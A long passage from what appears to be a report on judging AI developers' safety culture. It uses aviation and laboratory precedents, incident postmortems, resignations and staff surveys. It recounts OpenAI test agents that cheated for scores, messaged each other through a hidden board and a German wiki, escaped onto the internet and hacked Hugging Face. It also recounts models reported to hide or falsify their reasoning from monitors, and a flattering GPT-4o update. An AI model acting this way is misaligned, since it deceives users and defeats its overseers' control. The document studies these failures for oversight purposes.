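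A serious weakness of the substitution test is that everyone on a team will pass it if they have all become used to ignoring alerts. Thiokol's engineers could have passed it over the O-rings in 1984, because most of their colleagues also accepted some erosion. A pass is therefore a reason to worry about the whole team as well as a reason not to single out one person. Sidney Dekker, who wrote about drift into failure, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where a company draws it. If the engineer's manager had been pressing for the demonstration, somebody else should decide whether the engineer's conduct was acceptable.

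The FAA's waiver is narrower than this. It would cover the engineer who chose the wrong name, but probably not the one who was tired of false alarms, because he switched the alert off deliberately. Yet his report would be the most useful because it would show that the alert doesn't work. Many software companies offer broader protection through blameless postmortems, written reviews that look for causes in systems and don't single anyone out.

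A safety management system turns such habits into formal duties, and regulators now require airlines to have one. The same alert can illustrate its four parts. *Safety policy* states who is responsible, so a named executive would answer for any agent that runs without monitoring. *Safety risk management* means looking for hazards before they cause harm and deciding how to control them. Someone should have foreseen that engineers would switch off an alert that was usually wrong, and perhaps required a second person's approval to do so. *Safety assurance* checks whether the controls work in practice, for example by counting the hours that alerts were off each month. *Safety promotion* covers training and communication, including telling other teams what happened.

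A 2012 review by Matthew Thomas for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found some evidence that organizations with these systems had fewer accidents, but it found few rigorous studies and no agreement about which parts mattered most. A company can also write all four parts into a manual without changing the alert.

### Laboratories, where experts run their own affairs

Research laboratories are much more like AI companies than airlines are. Airline crews fly standard planes by standard procedures. In a laboratory, a well-known scientist runs a team with little interference, the staff are often young and ambitious, and the experiments may never have been done before. A university that pushes the scientist too hard on safety may lose them to a rival, as an AI company may lose a star researcher.

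Sheharbano Sangji was a 23-year-old research assistant in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On 29 December 2008, she was drawing up a liquid that ignites on contact with air when the plunger came out of her syringe. Her clothes caught fire. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. UCLA's own safety inspectors had visited about two months earlier and noted that people in that laboratory were working without lab coats, but the problem remained when the fire broke out. The inspectors had left a report, whereas radiation staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant could stop the work.

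Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the university and the professor who ran the laboratory. Both settled without a conviction, and the university's settlement included safety reforms. The case attracted attention across academic chemistry, and the National Academies examined the field in *Safe Science* (2014). The report recommended that university presidents take responsibility for safety culture and that professors' promotion and pay depend partly on how well they foster it. It also recommended that people be able to report accidents and near misses without punishment, including through an anonymous system whose reports other universities could learn from. The recommendation on promotion and pay is probably the most relevant to AI companies, since a researcher who gets a bonus for a launch and nothing for a careful delay has a financial incentive not to delay.

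Government laboratories have had similar problems despite much stricter rules. In June 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent samples to laboratories with less protection. They discovered that some of the bacteria might still be alive only because they had happened to leave the test plates in an incubator for about a week longer than planned. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. The CDC's investigation put most weight on the lack of an approved written plan for the experiment, which used a new procedure that no senior scientist had checked.

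The CDC also revealed that one of its flu laboratories had accidentally sent a dangerous strain of bird flu to another laboratory that year. The flu laboratory had known for about six weeks before the agency's leaders heard about it. On 1 July 2014, workers clearing out a government storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six old vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box, and two of them contained live virus. An international agreement allows only two laboratories in the world to keep smallpox, and neither is in Bethesda. The vials probably dated from the 1950s, so inspections had missed them for decades, presumably because inspectors checked only what was on the inventory. AI companies have a similar problem with old copies of a model's weights that someone saved for an experiment and forgot.

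In a 2012 survey of about 2,400 researchers by the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, Nature's publisher and the software company BioRAFT, 86% considered their laboratory a safe place to work. Yet nearly half had been injured at work, and many reported working alone or without proper safety training. More than a quarter of the junior researchers had suffered an injury that they never reported to their supervisor. The sample was not random, and many of the injuries were minor cuts or animal bites, so researchers could have been injured and still reasonably considered their laboratory safe. But a company that asked its staff only whether they felt safe would have received a high score and missed the injuries, the underreporting and the gaps in training.

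Infections are harder to count than injuries, because someone who catches a disease at work may not know where it came from. When the microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike surveyed about 5,000 US laboratories for a 1951 paper, they learned of 1,342 infections, only a third of which had appeared in the scientific literature. In later work, Pike could trace less than a fifth of infections to a known accident. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 309 published infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021. The true number is almost certainly higher, but nobody can say by how much, because most countries don't require laboratories to report infections. Canada does require licensed laboratories to report exposures to the government. When such a requirement is new, a sudden rise in reported infections may only mean that people have started to report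 them.

### The missing neutral body

An AI developer could adopt most of the aviation methods without anyone's permission. It could stage a simulated launch in which a junior tester finds a dangerous result and senior staff are told to dismiss it, then have everyone practise the four steps. It could tell staff its three classes of conduct before the next incident and promise that someone outside the team will judge each case. It could also give its safety staff the authority that UCLA's inspectors lacked. These measures would take a few days of staff time and would occasionally delay a launch.

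An AI company can't create a counterpart to NASA's role in aviation on its own. If a tester at one company discovers that agents can switch off their own monitoring, the other companies need to know, and she needs to be able to report it to an organisation that can't fire or sue her. Existing channels only partly meet this need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lets its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it belongs to the companies. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, but most of the value of aviation's system comes from reports of near misses.

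Aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy at AI developers. NASA could attract reports partly because pilots feared losing their licences and the FAA could promise not to take them. AI researchers don't need licences and mostly fear their employers, so protection would have to come from the companies or from a new law. Removing names helps protect people who report in aviation because NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from across the industry. There are only a few frontier developers, so a description of an unusual test might quickly identify both the company and the author. Some reports would also contain instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, so publishing them in a database like NASA's would be dangerous.

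These problems would affect how such a body is designed more than whether it should exist. It could share detailed reports only with the developers' security teams, publish general warnings months later, and combine similar cases so that no single one can be recognized. Developers could agree by contract not to try to identify who wrote a report or discipline them for honest errors. The body would still need its own experts, as NASA's system has, to recognize the rare report that describes a potential disaster among many routine ones.

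## What AI developers' own incident reports show

AI developers have no neutral body like NASA's to collect reports of mistakes, so outsiders learn about accidents mostly from journalists and from companies' reviews of themselves. One of the most detailed reviews is OpenAI's account of how, in July 2026, its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It roughly follows the format of a blameless postmortem, which software companies were using for years before they had AI agents.

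### How a blameless postmortem works

John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in a 2012 essay that drew on Sidney Dekker's work on human error. Google's engineers described it more fully in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* and credited medicine and aviation with the idea. They argued that an engineer who expects punishment will leave out details that others need to prevent a repeat.

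In the case of the engineer who switched off the wrong alert because two had similar names, the team first uses logs and messages to write a timeline of when he switched it off, when the agent opened the first file, and when a colleague noticed. The team then lists the contributing causes, usually several. Here they might be the confusing names, the lack of a second approval, and the lack of a message when an alert is off. The team chooses a fix for each cause and assigns each fix an owner and a deadline. Google's template also has a heading for where the team got lucky, which makes it useful for near misses.

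An assessor can learn a good deal about culture from an incident report. It can show whether staff or a customer noticed the problem, who heard about it and how soon, whether the person who noticed it could stop the work, and whether the company admits that someone had warned it earlier. Even a blameless review has to cover decisions, since readers need to know that someone let a test continue, and why.

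### From late May to late July at OpenAI

During an internal test of hacking skills, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, all to get better scores. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to reconstruct much of what its staff knew.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
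|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
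| 11–13 July | Nothing, although the main intrusion at Hugging Face was under way | The tests went on |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | Told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly the next day |

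OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed something wrong three times before the main intrusion, the first time more than six weeks earlier. But on 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, later confirmed this on X and added that the team's theory that day had been "wildly different" from what it now knows. It is less clear who could have stopped the test in June, because OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against it without saying who had the final decision.

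### The admission and the new rules

OpenAI's technical report said that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day, used "should" instead of "could" and acknowledged that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. This is a substantial admission, and it is much more useful to an assessor than a statement that the models were unexpectedly clever.

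OpenAI's changes to incident response mostly address the gaps in the table. It is writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe the night before the Challenger launch. On 19 July, hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the agents, which did further damage inside OpenAI's network during that time.

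The company estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but better detection wouldn't have been enough on 27 June, when a tool raised an alert, people investigated it, and the test continued anyway. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, provided staff use it when a launch is close.

OpenAI's published plan lists dozens of measures, some complete and many still in development, but unlike a good postmortem, it doesn't give each one an owner and a completion date. The company may keep those details in an internal version. An assessor could ask to see it, and return in six months to check how many measures were behind schedule.

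### Normalization or scattered information

The June decision looks at first like normalization of deviance. Agents were doing something they weren't supposed to, nothing terrible had followed, and the test went on. OpenAI was also familiar with models cheating on their tasks, and calls fighting this a "constant effort". People easily treat a familiar problem as routine, as NASA did with falling foam.

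But OpenAI's account contains nothing comparable to NASA's decision to raise its limit on seal damage. It doesn't indicate that the people who saw the agents' messages in May saw them again in June, or that anyone decided such messages were acceptable.

A simpler explanation is that the information was scattered. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the responders in July dealt with what probably looked like an ordinary break-in. An alert about hacking is also hard to interpret during a test of hacking. Suppose such tests set off 100 alerts a month, and 99 are for behavior the test was meant to provoke. Someone who always lets the test continue will be right 99 times and will seem sensible until the one real problem occurs. Staff may also have been overloaded, but OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts they handled or how many people were on duty, so this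 is a guess.

Scattered information explains what happened in May and June better than what happened on 7 July, when responders already knew that the break-in was serious. They closed the routes they had found, and the hacking tests resumed within two days. The agents were back on the internet a day later. This is closer to NASA's decision to keep flying shuttles while engineers were still working on the foam.

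Executives may also have made a more deliberate choice. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees worried that the newest models weren't being properly monitored during testing, which Business Standard also reported under the same title (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If this account is accurate, the executives had heard the general warning and put the release schedule first. It doesn't show that any of them knew about the agents' messages.

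OpenAI's report doesn't include the reason that on-call staff gave on 27 June. Knowing it would help to settle the question. A reason such as "the agents always do that" would point to normalization, "we thought it was part of the test" to confusion, and "we can't delay the work" to pressure.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's report includes several pages on how rewards during training taught its models to cheat. OpenAI doesn't discuss what its staff were rewarded for, whether a release date affected the decision to resume testing, or what would have happened to an employee who stopped a test over what turned out to be a false alarm. It did say that the report focused on technical lessons and that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

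In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained of a lack of deep reflection and pointed out that OpenAI had published none of its employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair, because a company can explain why staff made a decision without naming them. But his claim that a team had decided not to pass the information up goes beyond the evidence, since the team might have told a manager who did nothing, or not realized that the information mattered.

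The outside review couldn't fill this gap. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an AI testing nonprofit, and one from Redwood Research examined what the agents did. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the review's scope, and the researchers had only six days on site (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

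Hugging Face published its postmortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. The Hugging Face report included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's was almost all prose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The victim of a break-in has less to be embarrassed about, which is one reason to compare both sides' accounts when both exist.

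OpenAI had also kept quiet about a similar case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It argued, correctly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own framework. But the August report could have mentioned the wiki without such a standard, if its writers knew about it.

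The next report could be less candid. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that by early October OpenAI had fired two safety researchers who had worked on its investigation. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the firings to the incident. The researchers denied leaking and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who don't know the reason for the firings may put less in writing.

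### A flattering model and a contractor's mistake

OpenAI had published a franker review of one of its own decisions the year before. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or acting on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In a post in May, it explained that the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said that launching it anyway was "the wrong call".

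That review answers most of an assessor's questions. Some staff noticed the problem and their doubts reached the people deciding on the launch, who gave more weight to numbers than to a vague unease. OpenAI also admitted that none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. It was less forthcoming about incentives. It explained that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, since people often like to hear that they are right, but it did not say whether it had been drawn to those ratings because it wanted more users.

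OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. The promise was sensible, but a company that writes each new rule in response to the last incident can easily miss the next one. This rule would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, because the model that drove it was never meant for release.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Meta had told a model to break into a fictitious company, but it broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta blamed Irregular, a contractor that helped run the test, for mistakenly giving the model internet access. Anthropic attributed three cases of its own to the same error by Irregular, according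 to The Inquirer (2026). Irregular has since fixed the problem and is working on standards for safer testing.

This explanation is mainly technical. The contractor did make an error, but a full postmortem would also cover whether anyone at Anthropic or Meta had checked the set-up, who was watching the models, and why they didn't stop the tests sooner. Dividing up the work had left a similar gap in checking at the Macondo well. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, despite its omissions, is more useful to outsiders because it shows when OpenAI's own staff missed a chance to act.

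### Why more reports can be good news

Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's one share a single cause, so a simple count would be misleading. If one company noticed the error before the others' tests began, a shared system for reporting near misses might have prevented some of the incidents.

A rise in reports may also mean only that people have become more willing to report, as with laboratory infections. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents one year and staff report 10% of them, and the next year it has 60 and they report 40%. Reports rise from 10 to 24 although the company has become safer. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, found in a 1996 study of hospital units that teams with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes.

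Laws also affect the count. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that EU rules require developers to report serious incidents but may not cover a model that never went on the market, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A company that reports such a case voluntarily will look worse than a rival that says nothing. METR's researchers acknowledged that they considered this when editing their report, because they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

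More reports aren't always good news, because a company could have both a more open culture and more accidents. Two other figures are harder to misread: the share of incidents that a company's own staff find before outsiders do, and the time between the first sign of trouble and the decision to stop the work. At OpenAI, that time was 54 days, from about 26 May to 19 July. If the company reported twice as many incidents next year but typically stopped the work within a day, it would probably be safer.

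## Insider accounts, leaks and investigative reporting

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident gives dates but not staff's reasons for letting the hacking tests continue. People who have worked at a company can sometimes explain such decisions. Since 2024, many employees of AI developers have criticized their companies in resignation posts, open letters, interviews and court testimony.

Much of this testimony isn't about safety culture. Unlike a report that a manager ignored a failed test, the claim that nobody should be building superhuman AI yet is about the whole industry. Someone could make that claim after years at a very careful company, just as an opponent of nuclear power might resign from a well-run plant.

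### What people said when they resigned

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is the best-known case. His complaint was about culture: he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had been "struggling for compute", or computing power, as Lawfare recounts. Altman agreed at the time that the company had more to do. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, puts the amount the team received at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The size of the shortfall depends on what the 1–2% is a share of, which OpenAI's usage logs could show.

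Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

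Coxon's charge against Anthropic is partly about the industry, since any company in a race could face it. But it also describes what Schein called a basic assumption. If everyone at a company takes for granted that a rival would do worse, they can use that belief to justify almost any launch.

Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both confirmed that people at Anthropic think the technology could be catastrophic. Their statements are weak evidence that the company ignores warnings and, because they could make them under their own names, modest evidence that it tolerates dissent.

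Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also left their companies that September.

Several staff who left earlier spoke mainly about the industry as a whole. TweakTown's *OpenAI senior safety staffer leaves company to write unbiased warning* reports that Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, wrote in 2024 that no frontier lab was ready for it and thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to build such systems a very risky gamble.

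Others objected to a particular decision. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over how the company handled a deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He was describing a gap between espoused and enacted values, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, so outsiders can't check his claim.

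### David Robinson's argument

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he thinks this approach inevitably produces failures and that the stakes rise as the technology improves. His main example is OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep, and lock hospitals out of their own computers, a problem that a company would be too late to fix if it waited for it to appear.

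David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, doesn't blame individuals. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart people who "try to make good choices". He thinks they can't take enough care because the company sprints from one launch to the next. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

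Robinson wants AI labs to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, where a single human mistake shouldn't be able to cause a disaster. That requires "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He argues that AI companies don't know how to work this way, but other people do. He also calls for a new science of keeping autonomous agents under control, and doesn't think new rules and laws will be enough.

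OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this concerns safeguards, whereas Robinson's complaint was about haste. OpenAI's decision that same week to cancel the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests was a better answer. But the cancellation came after months of public criticism over the Hugging Face attack, so it isn't strong evidence about how OpenAI made the 12 decisions Robinson saw.

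Robinson was well placed to know whether testers had enough time. An assessor should ask him which launches were rushed, what staff skipped, and who decided. Only part of his remedy is possible today, because nobody yet understands a new AI model as well as nuclear operators understand a reactor. This is presumably why he also wants a new science.

### Open letters

In "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies had little obligation to share what they knew about the risks. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

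All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Their anonymity may be more informative than the text, since it shows that they saw a risk in signing a fairly mild request.

"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, calls for tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is strong evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common inside the industry, but it reveals little about any one company's culture, because a signer may think her own employer is careful and still want the government to restrain all developers at once.

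### Anonymous sources

Anonymous sources can give reporters more detail about a launch. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for those tests acknowledged that the schedule was compressed but said there had been enough time. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. Both sides agreed that the schedule was tight but disagreed about whether this had made the tests worse. An outside expert could judge that from the test records.

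*AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report (Mills, November 2026), draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to these sources, some of the models hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether.

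Most of this concerns the technology. The claims about culture are that employees fear executives will put profit before safety, and that executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Marks's statement that senior people worry most, although he was writing about employees in general and may not have had chief executives in mind. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but readers can't tell whether they come from many different teams or from one close-knit group.

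An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay is useful evidence because it is specific enough to check.

### Documents and sworn testimony

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files" in June 2025. It collects documents, letters and earlier reporting about OpenAI's leadership, finances and culture. It is a convenient archive, but much of it had appeared elsewhere, so a complaint that an assessor finds in both a newspaper and the Files should count only once.

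Some accounts concern the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The article described Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" before his removal. The board had also learned that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

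Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and his lawyers questioned several people under oath. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the directors accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He acknowledged that much of the evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had known some of it only second-hand.

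People who lie under oath risk prosecution, so sworn testimony deserves more weight than a social media post. But lawyers ask about whatever will help their client. Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's promises as a charity, so even a long transcript may not cover whether a junior tester could delay a launch.

### Employees who describe more care

In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI after about a year, published a mostly friendly account of working there. He wrote that safety got more attention than outsiders might guess, with many people working on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. He saw less focus on risks such as power-seeking AI. He also described building Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks of late nights.

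This account is compatible with Leike's, because OpenAI could have had many people working on misuse and too few on models that act against their developers' intentions. The Hugging Face intrusion a year later was closer to the second problem.

Even researchers who leave for a rival may not be doing so in protest. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought resignations had decimated its staff working on the safety of human-level AI. Those who had left included OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. But when Schulman moved to Anthropic that August, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman attributed the departures to his "vibes" not fitting much of traditional AI safety. If he is right, some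 people left because they disagreed with him about which dangers matter, which can happen even at a company that listens to warnings.

Employees can also change what a company does. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. OpenAI's president also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticized. A spokesperson called internal debate "a good thing", though OpenAI fired employees over sensitive information that same week.

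Curi attributes the researchers' influence to the shortage of people with their skills, some of whom receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A famous scientist may be able to change OpenAI's position on a bill while a new tester can't get an extra two days. By contrast, the rule on US Navy carriers let even the most junior sailor stop a landing.

### How to weigh a witness

A claim Kokotajlo made to The New York Times in 2024 is an example of good testimony. He said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed after publication that they had. The claim was specific enough for Microsoft to check, and Microsoft confirmed the model's use despite having good reason to deny it.

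An assessor should also ask how a witness knows what they report. Leike ran the team that he said was short of computing power. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on that team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation came as a shock to him. If a colleague on the same team could be surprised, an engineer elsewhere in the company may know very little about how its leaders treat safety concerns, though she may still be an excellent witness about whether her own manager lets her finish a test.

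An insider's willingness to lose money in order to speak freely is a sign of sincerity. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that restricted criticism, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) But sincere insiders can still be mistaken, particularly about a colleague's motives.

Both critics and defenders of a company can have motives that bias their accounts. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within two weeks of his post, and people who leave may want to justify the decision or sell a book. Employees who defend a company often own its shares, and its spokespeople are paid to defend it. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it matters much less once someone has found a log or email that supports the claim.

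### What one resignation is worth

Suppose that each year 1 in 10,000 employees of a careful company resigns with public criticism, compared with 1 in 1,000 at a careless one. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table gives the chance of at least one such resignation in a year.

| Number of staff | Careful company | Careless company | How many times as likely at the careless company |
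|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 8 |

If an assessor initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, learning that it lost at least one critic in a year should raise the estimated chance that it is careless to about 72% if it has 5,000 staff and 89% if it has 500. The increase is smaller for the larger company because large companies will lose a public critic fairly often even if they are careful.

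The number of resignations matters more. At a company of 5,000, exactly five resignations in a year would be about 1,100 times as likely if the company was careless as if it was careful, provided the five people decided independently. They rarely do, since one person's public resignation can encourage the next. Coxon, Benton and Engels left within weeks of one another, during a summer of alarming news about AI agents, and two of the three worked for the same company. An assessor should treat such a cluster as stronger evidence than one resignation but much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

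The calculation also depends on critics being free to speak. If confidentiality terms and the fear of losing shares silenced nine out of ten critics at the careless company, its rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, the same as the careful company's, and resignations would no longer help tell the two apart.

A company can draw less public criticism than its competitors without being safer. Some insiders almost never speak publicly, because a contractor may need the next contract and a foreign employee may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. A company that hires few safety researchers also has few people who would resign over safety. OpenAI has attracted most of the public criticism, according to Nolan, but it also hired many people who cared enough about safety risks to leave.

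## Staff surveys and interviews

The few employees who criticize their employer in public are not typical of its staff. A questionnaire can reach the others, including junior testers who would never post under their own names. Companies in dangerous industries have used questionnaires to measure safety climate, or staff's perceptions of safety, for more than forty years. Consultants surveyed staff at the Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon within a few months of the explosions there, so there is some evidence of how useful the answers were.

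### How a questionnaire measures climate

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item safety questionnaire and tested it at 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Employees of the same company tended to give similar answers, and companies with better scores had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. The scores depended most on how workers saw management's attitude to safety and on whether they thought safety mattered in everyday production.

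Later questionnaires ask more directly about conflicts between safety and output. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, gave 3,952 workers at 36 factories one set of statements about top management and another about their direct supervisor. Workers rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and the average was the climate score. Most of the statements need only small changes to suit an AI company:

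| Who it is about | Statement for factory workers, in paraphrase | Possible version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | Considers safety when setting production schedules | Leaves time before a launch to deal with a bad test result |
| Top management | Gives safety staff the power they need | Lets safety testers stop a launch |
| Top management | Considers safety behaviour in promotions | Promotes people who delayed a launch for a good reason |
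| Direct supervisor | Refuses to ignore safety rules when work is late | Refuses to drop a planned test when a launch is late |
| Direct supervisor | Helps us learn to see problems before they arise | Helps us look for ways an agent could avoid monitoring |

The two sets of statements can produce quite different scores, because a supervisor decides each day how to apply the company's rules. In the factories, top management's score was related to how safely people worked only through the supervisor's score. When a group's score for its supervisor differed sharply from the company's overall score, the supervisor's was higher 84% of the time. Zohar and Luria suspected that top managers tolerate an unusually careful supervisor as long as it doesn't cost too much. An AI researcher with an excellent manager could therefore give very positive answers about a company that would overrule that manager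 before an important launch.

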